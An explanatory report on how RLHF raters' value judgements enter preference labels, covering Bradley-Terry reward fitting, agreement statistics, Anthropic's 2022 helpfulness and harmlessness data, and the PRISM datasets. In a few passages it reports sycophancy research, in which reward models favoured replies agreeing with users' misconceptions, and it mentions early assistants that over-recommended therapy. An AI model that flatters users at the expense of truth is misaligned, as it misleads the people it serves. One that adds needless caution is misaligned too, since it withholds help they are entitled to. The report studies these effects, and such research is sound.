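# Rater calibration in RLHF: how raters put value judgements into preference labels, and what a shared standard changes

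## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, today mostly a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of it. Its developers also want it to answer questions, keep a decent tone and avoid doing harm, but nobody has been able to express those aims as a formula a computer can optimise. People can, however, pick the better of two answers. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and trains the model to give answers that score well.

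Raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) choose between answers, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Raters have their own ideas of a good answer and their own readings of words like "helpful", so two raters will often choose opposite answers to the same question. Rater calibration means getting them to apply the same standard in the same way. The usual argument for calibration is that it reduces noise in the labels, which is true only to the extent that the differences between raters were noise in the first place.

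### From the rater's screen to the trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warm. It calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests doing one practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. By this stage the model has learned the question-and-answer format from worked examples, and it can write either reply.

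A rater sees the prompt, both replies and some way to choose between them, often a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point one from Anthropic's early work that has no middle, so the rater must pick a side. The usual training step discards most of this detail and keeps only which reply won. If one rater finds a warm reply slightly nicer than a blunt one, and another finds the blunt one insulting, both leave the same label. The winning reply isn't necessarily good, since both replies may be wrong.

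If several raters have judged the same pair, the developers may first combine their answers, a step that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts as one of four in the pipeline. The labels then go into training a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, the reward, in place of text. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

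P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards leaves P unchanged. For every label, training computes a penalty, −log P(chosen over rejected), and adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen reply a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1.

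The reward model must score replies that no rater saw, so it has to learn whatever features tend to go with being preferred. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of what goes into that single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the design of the rating screen.

In the last step, the language model writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly, but they depend on the raters just as much.

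AI models now supply preference labels too. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness and do without preferences. They still use human labels for items too hard for AI raters to judge reliably, for the ground truth behind evaluations, and for comparing finished models. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that nobody has properly studied the right balance between human and AI labels across domains. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This rule counts differences between raters as noise, an assumption this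 report questions.

### What the fit does when raters contradict each other

Suppose ten raters compare the two replies to the panicking user, and six choose the warm one. No pair of rewards can fit all ten choices. The total penalty is smallest when the warm reply's reward is about 0.41 higher, because the formula then gives that reply a 0.6 probability of being chosen, which matches the raters' split. The fitted rewards therefore represent the disagreement as a small difference in quality plus some randomness in the raters' choices.

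A lead of 0.41 is a sensible reading of one hesitant person's choices. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each rater this way, with their own reward function and choices that vary randomly around it, most when two replies are close. But the same lead also results from six raters who always want comfort and four who always want to be told to get on with it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot be used to identify the types of rater who produced them. Raters would have to rank three or more replies at a time to make that possible.

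When raters' preferences really differ, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, find that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies exactly as the Borda count does under ideal conditions, where the true share of raters who prefer each reply is known for every pair and the model can give each reply any score. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores a reply by its average share of wins against the other replies in the pool.

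When a reply's reward is its average share of choices against each rival, adding a third reply can change which one earns the highest reward, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose six of ten raters prefer a warm reply to a blunt one, and a long checklist is then added. The six rank the warm reply first, the blunt one second and the checklist last. The other four want no sympathy at all, so they rank the blunt reply first, the checklist second and the warm reply last. The warm reply gets 60% of the choices against each rival, so it scores 0.60. The blunt reply gets 40% against the warm one and 100% against the checklist, so it scores 0.70 and earns the highest reward, although six of the ten raters still prefer the warm one.

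Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model. The warm reply then wins both its comparisons and ranks first, as it would under a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. The same raters with the same opinions can therefore produce two different models, depending on whether the developer takes this vote, which looks like a data-cleaning step. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda outcome as favouring broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, and they note the old complaint that it rewards blandness.

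The final training step can then magnify a narrow majority. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. In the earlier example, the warm reply's reward is 0.41 higher than the blunt reply's. If the starting model writes each equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the warm reply 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With β at 10, it gives the warm reply about 98% of the time, even though four raters preferred the blunt one.

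Real reward models show a related effect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They then trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores (it predicted scores directly instead of using Bradley-Terry) and measured the gap between its scores for the two replies. The average gap was 1.57 where raters had agreed, 0.86 where most had called a tie, and 1.22 where they had diverged. The gap was therefore smaller when raters diverged than when they agreed, but on pairs where they had strong preferences in opposite directions it was 1.34, closer to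 the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same answer. If they judge 100 pairs of replies and agree on 70, their agreement rate is 0.70. Some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each rater chose at random, picking reply A half the time, they would be expected to both pick A on 25 pairs and both pick B on another 25, agreeing on 50 in total. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance, here (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

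The correction depends heavily on how often raters use each answer. If both had chosen A 80% of the time, chance would have produced 68 agreements, and the same 70 would give a kappa of about 0.06. This is one reason to be careful when comparing kappas between projects. For the two datasets above, Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a weighted kappa that penalizes large differences between raters more than small ones.

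Two other measures are common. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from the items rather than from the raters or error. Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and works with graded scales, missing data and any number of raters.

Developers use agreement figures to check their labels, and many also test raters against gold labels, which are answers that designers or experts have fixed in advance. Coyne points out that both checks assume a single standard for raters to converge on. If the aim is to learn what a varied population prefers, developers should not expect high agreement. Even where a single standard exists, agreement can rise because raters have come to share a mistake.

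### Two senses of calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" more often describes a model's probabilities. A weather model is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. Rater calibration is different, and either kind can exist without the other. If six raters in ten choose the warm reply and a reward model gives it a probability of 0.6, the model is well calibrated in the statistical sense, even if nobody has ever trained those raters. A reward model trained on labels from raters who have learned to choose the warm reply every time may still be far too confident on prompts it wasn't trained on.

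Raters can also move towards a standard without anyone teaching it, by seeing examples, getting feedback, noticing what their employer accepts and settling into habits. This is called implicit calibration. Practice alone may do little to increase agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same material before and after a long stretch of work on recognising social influence. Everyone got faster, but agreement between experts rose only from an alpha of 0.383 to 0.405, and among non-experts it stayed at about 0.29.

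In explicit calibration, someone teaches raters a stated standard and then checks whether they apply it. The usual tools are written guidelines, anchor examples (worked items that show what a given score means) and calibration sessions, in which raters score the same items separately, compare results and settle how the standard applies. Lambert writes that the first weeks of a typical six-week contract with a data vendor are "for further calibration", and that the buyer should expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer's own idea of the task also changes during those weeks. Calibration does not settle whose standard the raters should learn, or whether they act as stand-ins for the designers, as witnesses or as representatives of the public.

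### Four sources of disagreement

How much calibration can achieve depends on why raters disagreed to begin with.

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), practitioners mostly attributed errors to good-faith mistakes caused by tiredness or by shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Raters of preference pairs take shortcuts too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked their reading and found that they tended to skip the later part of a response, though in that dataset reading less was not associated with more disagreement.

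Raters may also disagree because they interpret the prompt or their instructions differently. For example, a prompt in Zhang and colleagues' data asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes itself as the server and the other shows the command line, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Unclear requests like this played a part in 20% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. Raters' instructions can be unclear too. Coyne gives the example of raters whose job is to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but who cannot tell whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own judgement. He suggests that this helps explain the low agreement in the field, which is plausible, though he does not test it.

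Raters also disagree because their values differ, so that two raters who understand the task in the same way still want different things from a response. Some of these differences are plainly moral, as when one reply explains acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the other says there are none. Far more are about style. When asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters disagreed about which response was better. Length was a cause of 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause (a single disagreement could have several). A stable preference for short answers enters the reward in the same way as a moral conviction, even if it may seem too slight to call a value.

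Finally, the same rater can score the same reply differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for raters who had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once. It found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Because the paper selected these cases for their inconsistency, they show that such swings happen but not how common they are.

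A single label doesn't reveal which of these produced it, but the pattern across many labels can help. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined sentiment labels that raters gave to political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. The most common confusion, between negative and neutral, lasted from the first batch to the last. The study attributes it to the language, in which indirect criticism can pass for a statement of fact. In the later batches, agreement between raters (kappa) fell and confusion grew between every pair of labels, as one would expect if raters had begun to label without paying attention.

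## Anthropic's 2022 preference data: raters left to define helpful and harmless

In April 2022 Anthropic described how it had trained a chat assistant on people's choices between replies. The assistant is long obsolete, but the preference data have been widely reused. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) counted at least 109,200 downloads and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on the data.

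The project is a useful starting point because its designers mostly declined to set a standard. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to know whether the training method worked, and they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. (OpenAI made the opposite choice in the same period and trained contractors to a set standard.)

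### Who the raters were and what they saw

Most of the raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people per task for small online jobs. Anthropic invited US-based workers who held the site's "Master" qualification, then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and someone's writing was easier to spot-check than their labels. Freelancers from Upwork brought the regular group to about 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly, mainly to the harmlessness task.

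In an anonymous survey of the regular raters, 19 of the 28 who answered were white, 20 had a degree and none was over 54. This is a narrow group to rely on for a common-sense definition of "helpful" and "harmless". Later datasets such as PRISM recruited people in dozens of countries.

The rater typed a message, the model produced two replies, and the rater marked a choice between them on a graded scale. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, usually for about four rounds. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, or red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training had to treat the other reply as better. Anthropic also tried asking for the less harmful reply, but raters sometimes found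 this confusing while they were trying to provoke harm. The researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. This left about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, so they did not have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for more help. The researchers set that balance when they mixed the data, and it had a large effect. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind. Earlier in the project, many of the trained assistants advised users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much training towards harmlessness and too little towards helpfulness, and they partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

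### What the instructions settled

Anthropic gave its raters more guidance than the phrase "left to define" suggests. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task included sample replies with a verdict on each, which were effectively anchor examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An exact price is a terrible reply because the assistant cannot know it. The best reply admits this and gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. Saying only that the assistant can't search the internet is good, but less helpful. In another example, about introducing a dog to a cat, Anthropic condemns an invented website, an invented statistic and the assistant's claim to have pets.

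The instructions also told raters to penalise pointless chatter and to expect politeness. They suggested that someone in a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. Anthropic staff talked with the regular group on Slack every day and discussed hard cases as they came up. One message proposed that red-teamers could count factual inaccuracy as a kind of harm.

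The designers gave raters a fair amount of guidance, mostly about honesty and humility, but left them to decide how cautious, long and warm a reply should be, and how far it should go along with the user. Some labels were mistakes even by the standard the raters were given. The instructions warned them to be very suspicious of web links, yet Bai and colleagues report that they often preferred replies containing links that did not work.

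### Agreement of 63%

Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters on about 63% of them, which they call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. If the researchers and the raters each picked both positions equally often, that is a kappa of about 0.26. They suspect the sample was bad, since their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

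The 63% agreement doesn't show whether the raters or the researchers were wrong, or whether either was. It is a bad result if the raters' job was to reproduce Anthropic's own judgement. But if their job was to contribute their own idea of helpfulness, the researchers' labels are just one more opinion. Coyne points out that raters giving their own views need to be a random or representative sample of the public. The project drew a little on both ideas, but its raters often disagreed with the researchers, and because they were thirty Americans chosen for their lively conversation, they weren't a random or representative sample either.

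Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement, for fairly sound reasons. When it had raters review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the two replies were harder to tell apart. Filtering would therefore have favoured raters who stuck to easy subjects. The models also changed almost weekly, so a rater's score from one week was of little use the next.

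The researchers also hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which mildly supports this hope. Fitting a single model to many people's choices may have cancelled some of their individual mistakes, but it can't cancel a habit that most of the raters shared, such as trusting a web link.

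### How a value enters a choice

Suppose a user asks how to come off a sleeping medicine. Reply A gives a full schedule with doses. Reply B describes the process in general terms, warns about withdrawal and recommends seeing a doctor first. Two raters agree that, out of ten, A deserves 8 for information and 3 for caution, while B deserves 5 for information and 7 for caution. They differ only in how much each quality matters to them.

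| Weight on information / caution | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6 | A |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 | B |

Neither rater has made a mistake. Raters who give information a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57, pick A, and those who give it a lower weight pick B. A third rater whose weight is close to 0.57 could easily choose A one day and B the next.

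A calibration session could bring the first two raters into agreement, but only by persuading at least one of them to care about different things. This would raise their agreement rate without correcting any errors. If one of them had instead given A an 8 for caution because they hadn't noticed that a dose was dangerous, pointing out the dose would correct a mistake and leave the rater's values unchanged.

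Anthropic's data would not show a disagreement like this one, because usually the only person who judged a pair of responses was the one holding the conversation. The two raters' weightings would show up only in the reward model, blended with everyone else's.

### Recovering the weights: agreement with the user

An audit can run this arithmetic backwards, starting from the choices and working out the weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive, and which better matched the user's own beliefs. Each comparison became +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted the formula

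P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + … + α23φ23)))

where each φ is the result for one feature and each α is its weight. This has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of named features in place of the difference in rewards.

The fitted weights for 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. Anthropic's own reward model, which had 52 billion parameters and used the full text, predicted about 72%. The small gap suggests that much of what the reward model had learned can be put into ordinary words. No single feature had a large effect. The strongest changed the probability of a reply being preferred by about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although its exact rank depended on the settings of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

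Sharma and colleagues read this as evidence that the data encourage sycophancy, where a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways. There are three reasons to be cautious about this reading. The features are GPT-4's opinions of the replies. The method produces one set of weights for all raters, so a modest average might come from a few who strongly favoured agreement and many who didn't care. And a reply that agrees with the user is bad only if the user is wrong.

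*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes up the last of these by re-examining the Anthropic data and two other preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. This weakens the claim that raters taught models to flatter, but it is consistent with a narrower claim that raters rewarded agreement more than it deserved in some subjects and under some rating procedures.

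A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests how this could happen without any rater valuing deference. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers two replies, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. These raters were not the users who held the false belief, so they had no pride to protect. More likely, some couldn't tell which reply was true.

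The researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a later Anthropic assistant, on similar pairs. It scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction contradicted the user, so a preference for agreement cannot explain the gap between them, and the detail or persuasiveness of the reply must have mattered a good deal.

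### Classifying the values in a conversation

Obi and colleagues tried to measure values directly. They drew up a list of seven groups of values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 items from the Anthropic data. After several rounds of discussion, the five independently labelled the same 200 items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Agreement on preference labels is usually far lower, but these researchers were sorting texts into categories rather than choosing the reply they preferred. The team then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier was about 80% accurate, and when people checked 500 of its results, they found 84% correct.

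In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of items fell under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge. Justice and human or animal rights came last, with 3%. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data under-represent social and civic values, and they worry about using models trained on the data in fields such as medicine or law enforcement.

In the full dataset, however, the classifier put 33.84% of chosen conversations and 33.71% of rejected ones under wisdom and knowledge. The figures were 31.71% and 31.82% for information seeking, and 1.76% in both groups for justice and rights. If raters had favoured replies that expressed a particular value, that value should be more common among the chosen conversations. The near-identical shares suggest that the classifier mostly detected the conversation's topic. For example, a question about losing ten pounds quickly counts as well-being whatever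 the reply says.

The classifier's input limit is another reason to expect this. It processed at most 128 tokens of each text, about 95 words. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply, so in a longer conversation the classifier may never have reached the part that differed.

The raters also wrote the prompts, so the audit still shows what they asked about. They mostly asked for information and seldom raised questions of rights, so the reward model had few examples of how people want such questions handled. Obi and colleagues also found chosen replies with plainly objectionable content, including one that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. Such a choice doesn't show that the rater approved of the content, since the rater only had to pick the better of two replies.

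### Labelling 720 items again

The original data lack second opinions, so for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people judge each of 720 pairs, half from each task. The 33 raters, all taking a graduate computer science course, had an hour of interactive training, but the researchers deliberately did not define "quality". The raters compared the replies in each pair side by side and, at a different time, scored each reply separately from 1 to 5.

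In the side-by-side format, two raters gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. This is lower than Anthropic's 63%, but these raters could also answer that neither reply was better. Given how often they used each of the three answers, chance would produce agreement on only about 36% of pairs, so they agreed further above chance than Anthropic's researchers and raters did. Agreement was moderate in both projects, and the difference shouldn't be given much weight because the projects compared different kinds of people on different samples.

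Changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the rater. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each rater's side-by-side choices with the preferences implied by that rater's separate scores, the two matched on 60% of pairs. Measured by kappa, which was 0.50, raters look slightly more consistent with themselves than with each other. The sets of pairs that caused strong disagreement in each format overlapped by about 25%. They infer that few items are ambiguous in themselves. That may be right, but with only two raters per item, chance has a large effect on which pairs look contentious, so the overlap would be low even if some items were always hard.

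They also filtered the data by agreement. Removing the 13% of pairs on which two raters had differed most raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. Throwing out the largest disagreements raises kappa almost automatically. On every discarded pair, one rater had preferred A and the other B, at least one of them strongly. Careless labels can produce that pattern, but so can the two careful raters who weigh caution differently, and the filter does not distinguish between these causes.

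### Surface features and values

Surface features and values are hard to separate in the data. A surface feature is something a reader can notice without knowing whether the reply's content is good, such as its length, formatting, confident tone or stock refusal phrases. A value is something the rater wants from the reply, such as caution, respect for the user's autonomy (their right to decide for themselves) or deference to the user's opinion.

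In the sleeping-medicine example, the rater who weights caution at 0.6 scores A at 5.0 and B at 6.2. Suppose A is much longer, and this rater unknowingly adds 1.5 points to any reply that looks thorough. A now scores 6.5 and wins. The label is the same as the one from the rater who cares most about information, although this rater cares most about caution and was swayed by length.

Surface features help predict which reply raters chose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on the Anthropic data. From the text alone, all scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of preferred from rejected replies. With four added measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and reply), the best reached 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and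 the gain came from how they combined. But a refusal phrase is both a surface feature and the most common way for a model to be cautious. If a reward model gives weight to refusals, raters may have wanted caution, or they may have learned to recognise the phrase as the expected answer.

Much the same is true of the other features. A rater may prefer a long reply because it looks like effort, or because they want to understand the subject. They may like a confident tone because it is pleasant to read, or because they take it as evidence that the reply is true. Autonomy is even harder to find, because Obi and colleagues put it in the same category as privacy, fairness and the protection of animals from cruelty. Their figures therefore don't show whether raters liked replies that left a decision to the user.

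Researchers need to know more about raters than their choices to separate habits from values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,396 PRISM participants who stated what mattered to them in an AI's replies before rating any. Their ratings were tied at least as strongly to length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, as to the textual measures meant to capture their stated priorities. That might suggest that people reward a reply's appearance even when they say they want substance.

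Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. These participants knew their preference about length and acted on it, but their general priorities in the survey did not predict it. Nobody can run the same check on the released Anthropic data, because they contain the chosen and rejected conversations but not the raters' reasons or identities.

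## PRISM: how preferences differ between people and countries

Unlike the released Anthropic data, PRISM links every rating to the person who gave it, their background and their own account of what they want from an AI model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, collected the data in late 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good reply and steered them towards subjects on which people disagree.

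The PRISM dataset shows how preferences differ before anyone calibrates the raters. If the differences mostly follow country, age or gender, a developer can capture them by recruiting a balanced group of raters. If people within the same group differ just as much, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow, even with a balanced group.

### Recruitment and the rating task

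Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The sample included 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 country-specific studies, with quotas set to recruit similar numbers from each world region. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

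Each person first filled in a survey about their background. They wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, and used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on a subject that divides people where they live.

Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two replies at each later turn. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings. The project produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

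Unlike a choice between two replies, a slider records how strongly someone prefers a reply. But one person's 70 may be another's 50, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

### How large the group differences are

In the survey, most participants agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful. The average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants agreed far less on whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating there was 54 and the standard deviation was 26, so about a third of people answered below 28 or above 80.

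People's backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted each one. They found that 11% of the coefficients were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But when the researchers grouped messages with very similar wording, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random samples would be.

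A statistically significant difference can still be small. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 60% of the women and 50% of the men prefer the warmer of two replies. A gap that size would almost never arise by chance, but gender would explain only 1% of the variation in choices. Two people of the same gender would disagree 49% of the time, and a woman and a man 50% of the time.

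In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models differed between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. A ranking doesn't show the margins between models, so even a change of seven places can reflect a small difference. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the results varied a good deal, and no model stood clearly ahead of the others in the top ten. Some of the regional differences may therefore reflect who happened to be in each sample. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. The model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything.

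PRISM also simulates what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. In the US sample, letting 100 men choose produced worse results for the whole population than letting a representative group of 100 do so. Letting 100 white participants choose slightly improved the average result but left non-white participants worse off. The analysis compares whole distributions of outcomes and establishes the direction of these effects, but does not show that they are large.

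Differences between individuals are easier to see. Even the most popular model in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. Whichever single model was chosen, people would have preferred one of the others more than half the time.

People's preferences are harder to compare in PRISM because participants wrote their own messages and nearly always rated replies that nobody else saw. A difference between two people's scores might come from their tastes or from their questions. Kirk and colleagues found a few messages that several people had sent independently. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Individual differences persisted even among people who had sent the same message.

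The earlier *DICES Dataset* (2023) took the opposite approach by having many people judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations, and it recorded detailed demographic information on each rater. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the dataset as covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, and as treating differences of opinion as diversity instead of bias. Because the dataset stores the distribution of raters' votes instead of only a majority label, a researcher can check whether a 60/40 split on a conversation reflects disagreement between demographic groups or within them.

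### Predicting what a person will reward

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether knowing people's group membership helps predict their choices, as it should if membership explains much of what they prefer. Their basic model weighted features such as length and relevance the same way for everyone, and it correctly predicted the preferred reply in 65.8% of unseen pairs. Adding each person's demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, presumably because the model picked up patterns in one set of participants that did not hold for others. Groups may still have different preferences, but any differences were too small or too irregular for this method to use.

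Other personal information barely helped. The most useful kind, a participant's written comments on earlier replies, added 0.13 points. Replacing the basic model with a more flexible one that used no information about the individual added 1.11 points.

Individuals did differ, however. On average, an increase in length of one standard deviation raised a reply's score by 0.23 of a participant's usual spread of scores. The weight people gave to length varied, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter reply, other things being equal. But a typical participant had only six conversations, and when Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. The data therefore show that people weigh length differently, but are too limited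 to identify a particular person's preference.

People's stated priorities had a real but small connection with their ratings. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. People who said they cared more about a quality gave the matching text measure extra weight averaging only 0.09 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply, the extra weight was 0.93 points. Someone who says creativity matters does tend to prefer models that other people find creative, but the effect is small compared with that of length, where a one-step increase was worth 5.56 points.

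All the shared features, including which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen, accounted for about 26% of the variation in a person's scores within a conversation. The rest combines personal taste, unmeasured qualities of the reply, and raters scoring the same reply differently on different days.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had grown from 5% to 32%. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited their statement, mostly in small ways. Broad wishes seem to last, although people may find it easy to agree with their own words. Tastes can also change a lot without contradicting a statement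 that replies should be honest and polite.

The follow-up also tested how much a model gains from knowing an individual's preferences. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Average rating compared with the unmodified model (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama, a small open model from Meta | 0 |
| Llama trained on everyone's PRISM preferences together | +4.33 |
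| Llama trained on the same preferences, with a small added component for each person | +5.78 |
| Llama with a written description of the person in its instructions | −3.61 |

The personal component added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. When participants ranked the models instead of scoring them, the two trained models did not differ significantly. Three quarters of the improvement came from other people's preferences, pooled across dozens of countries.

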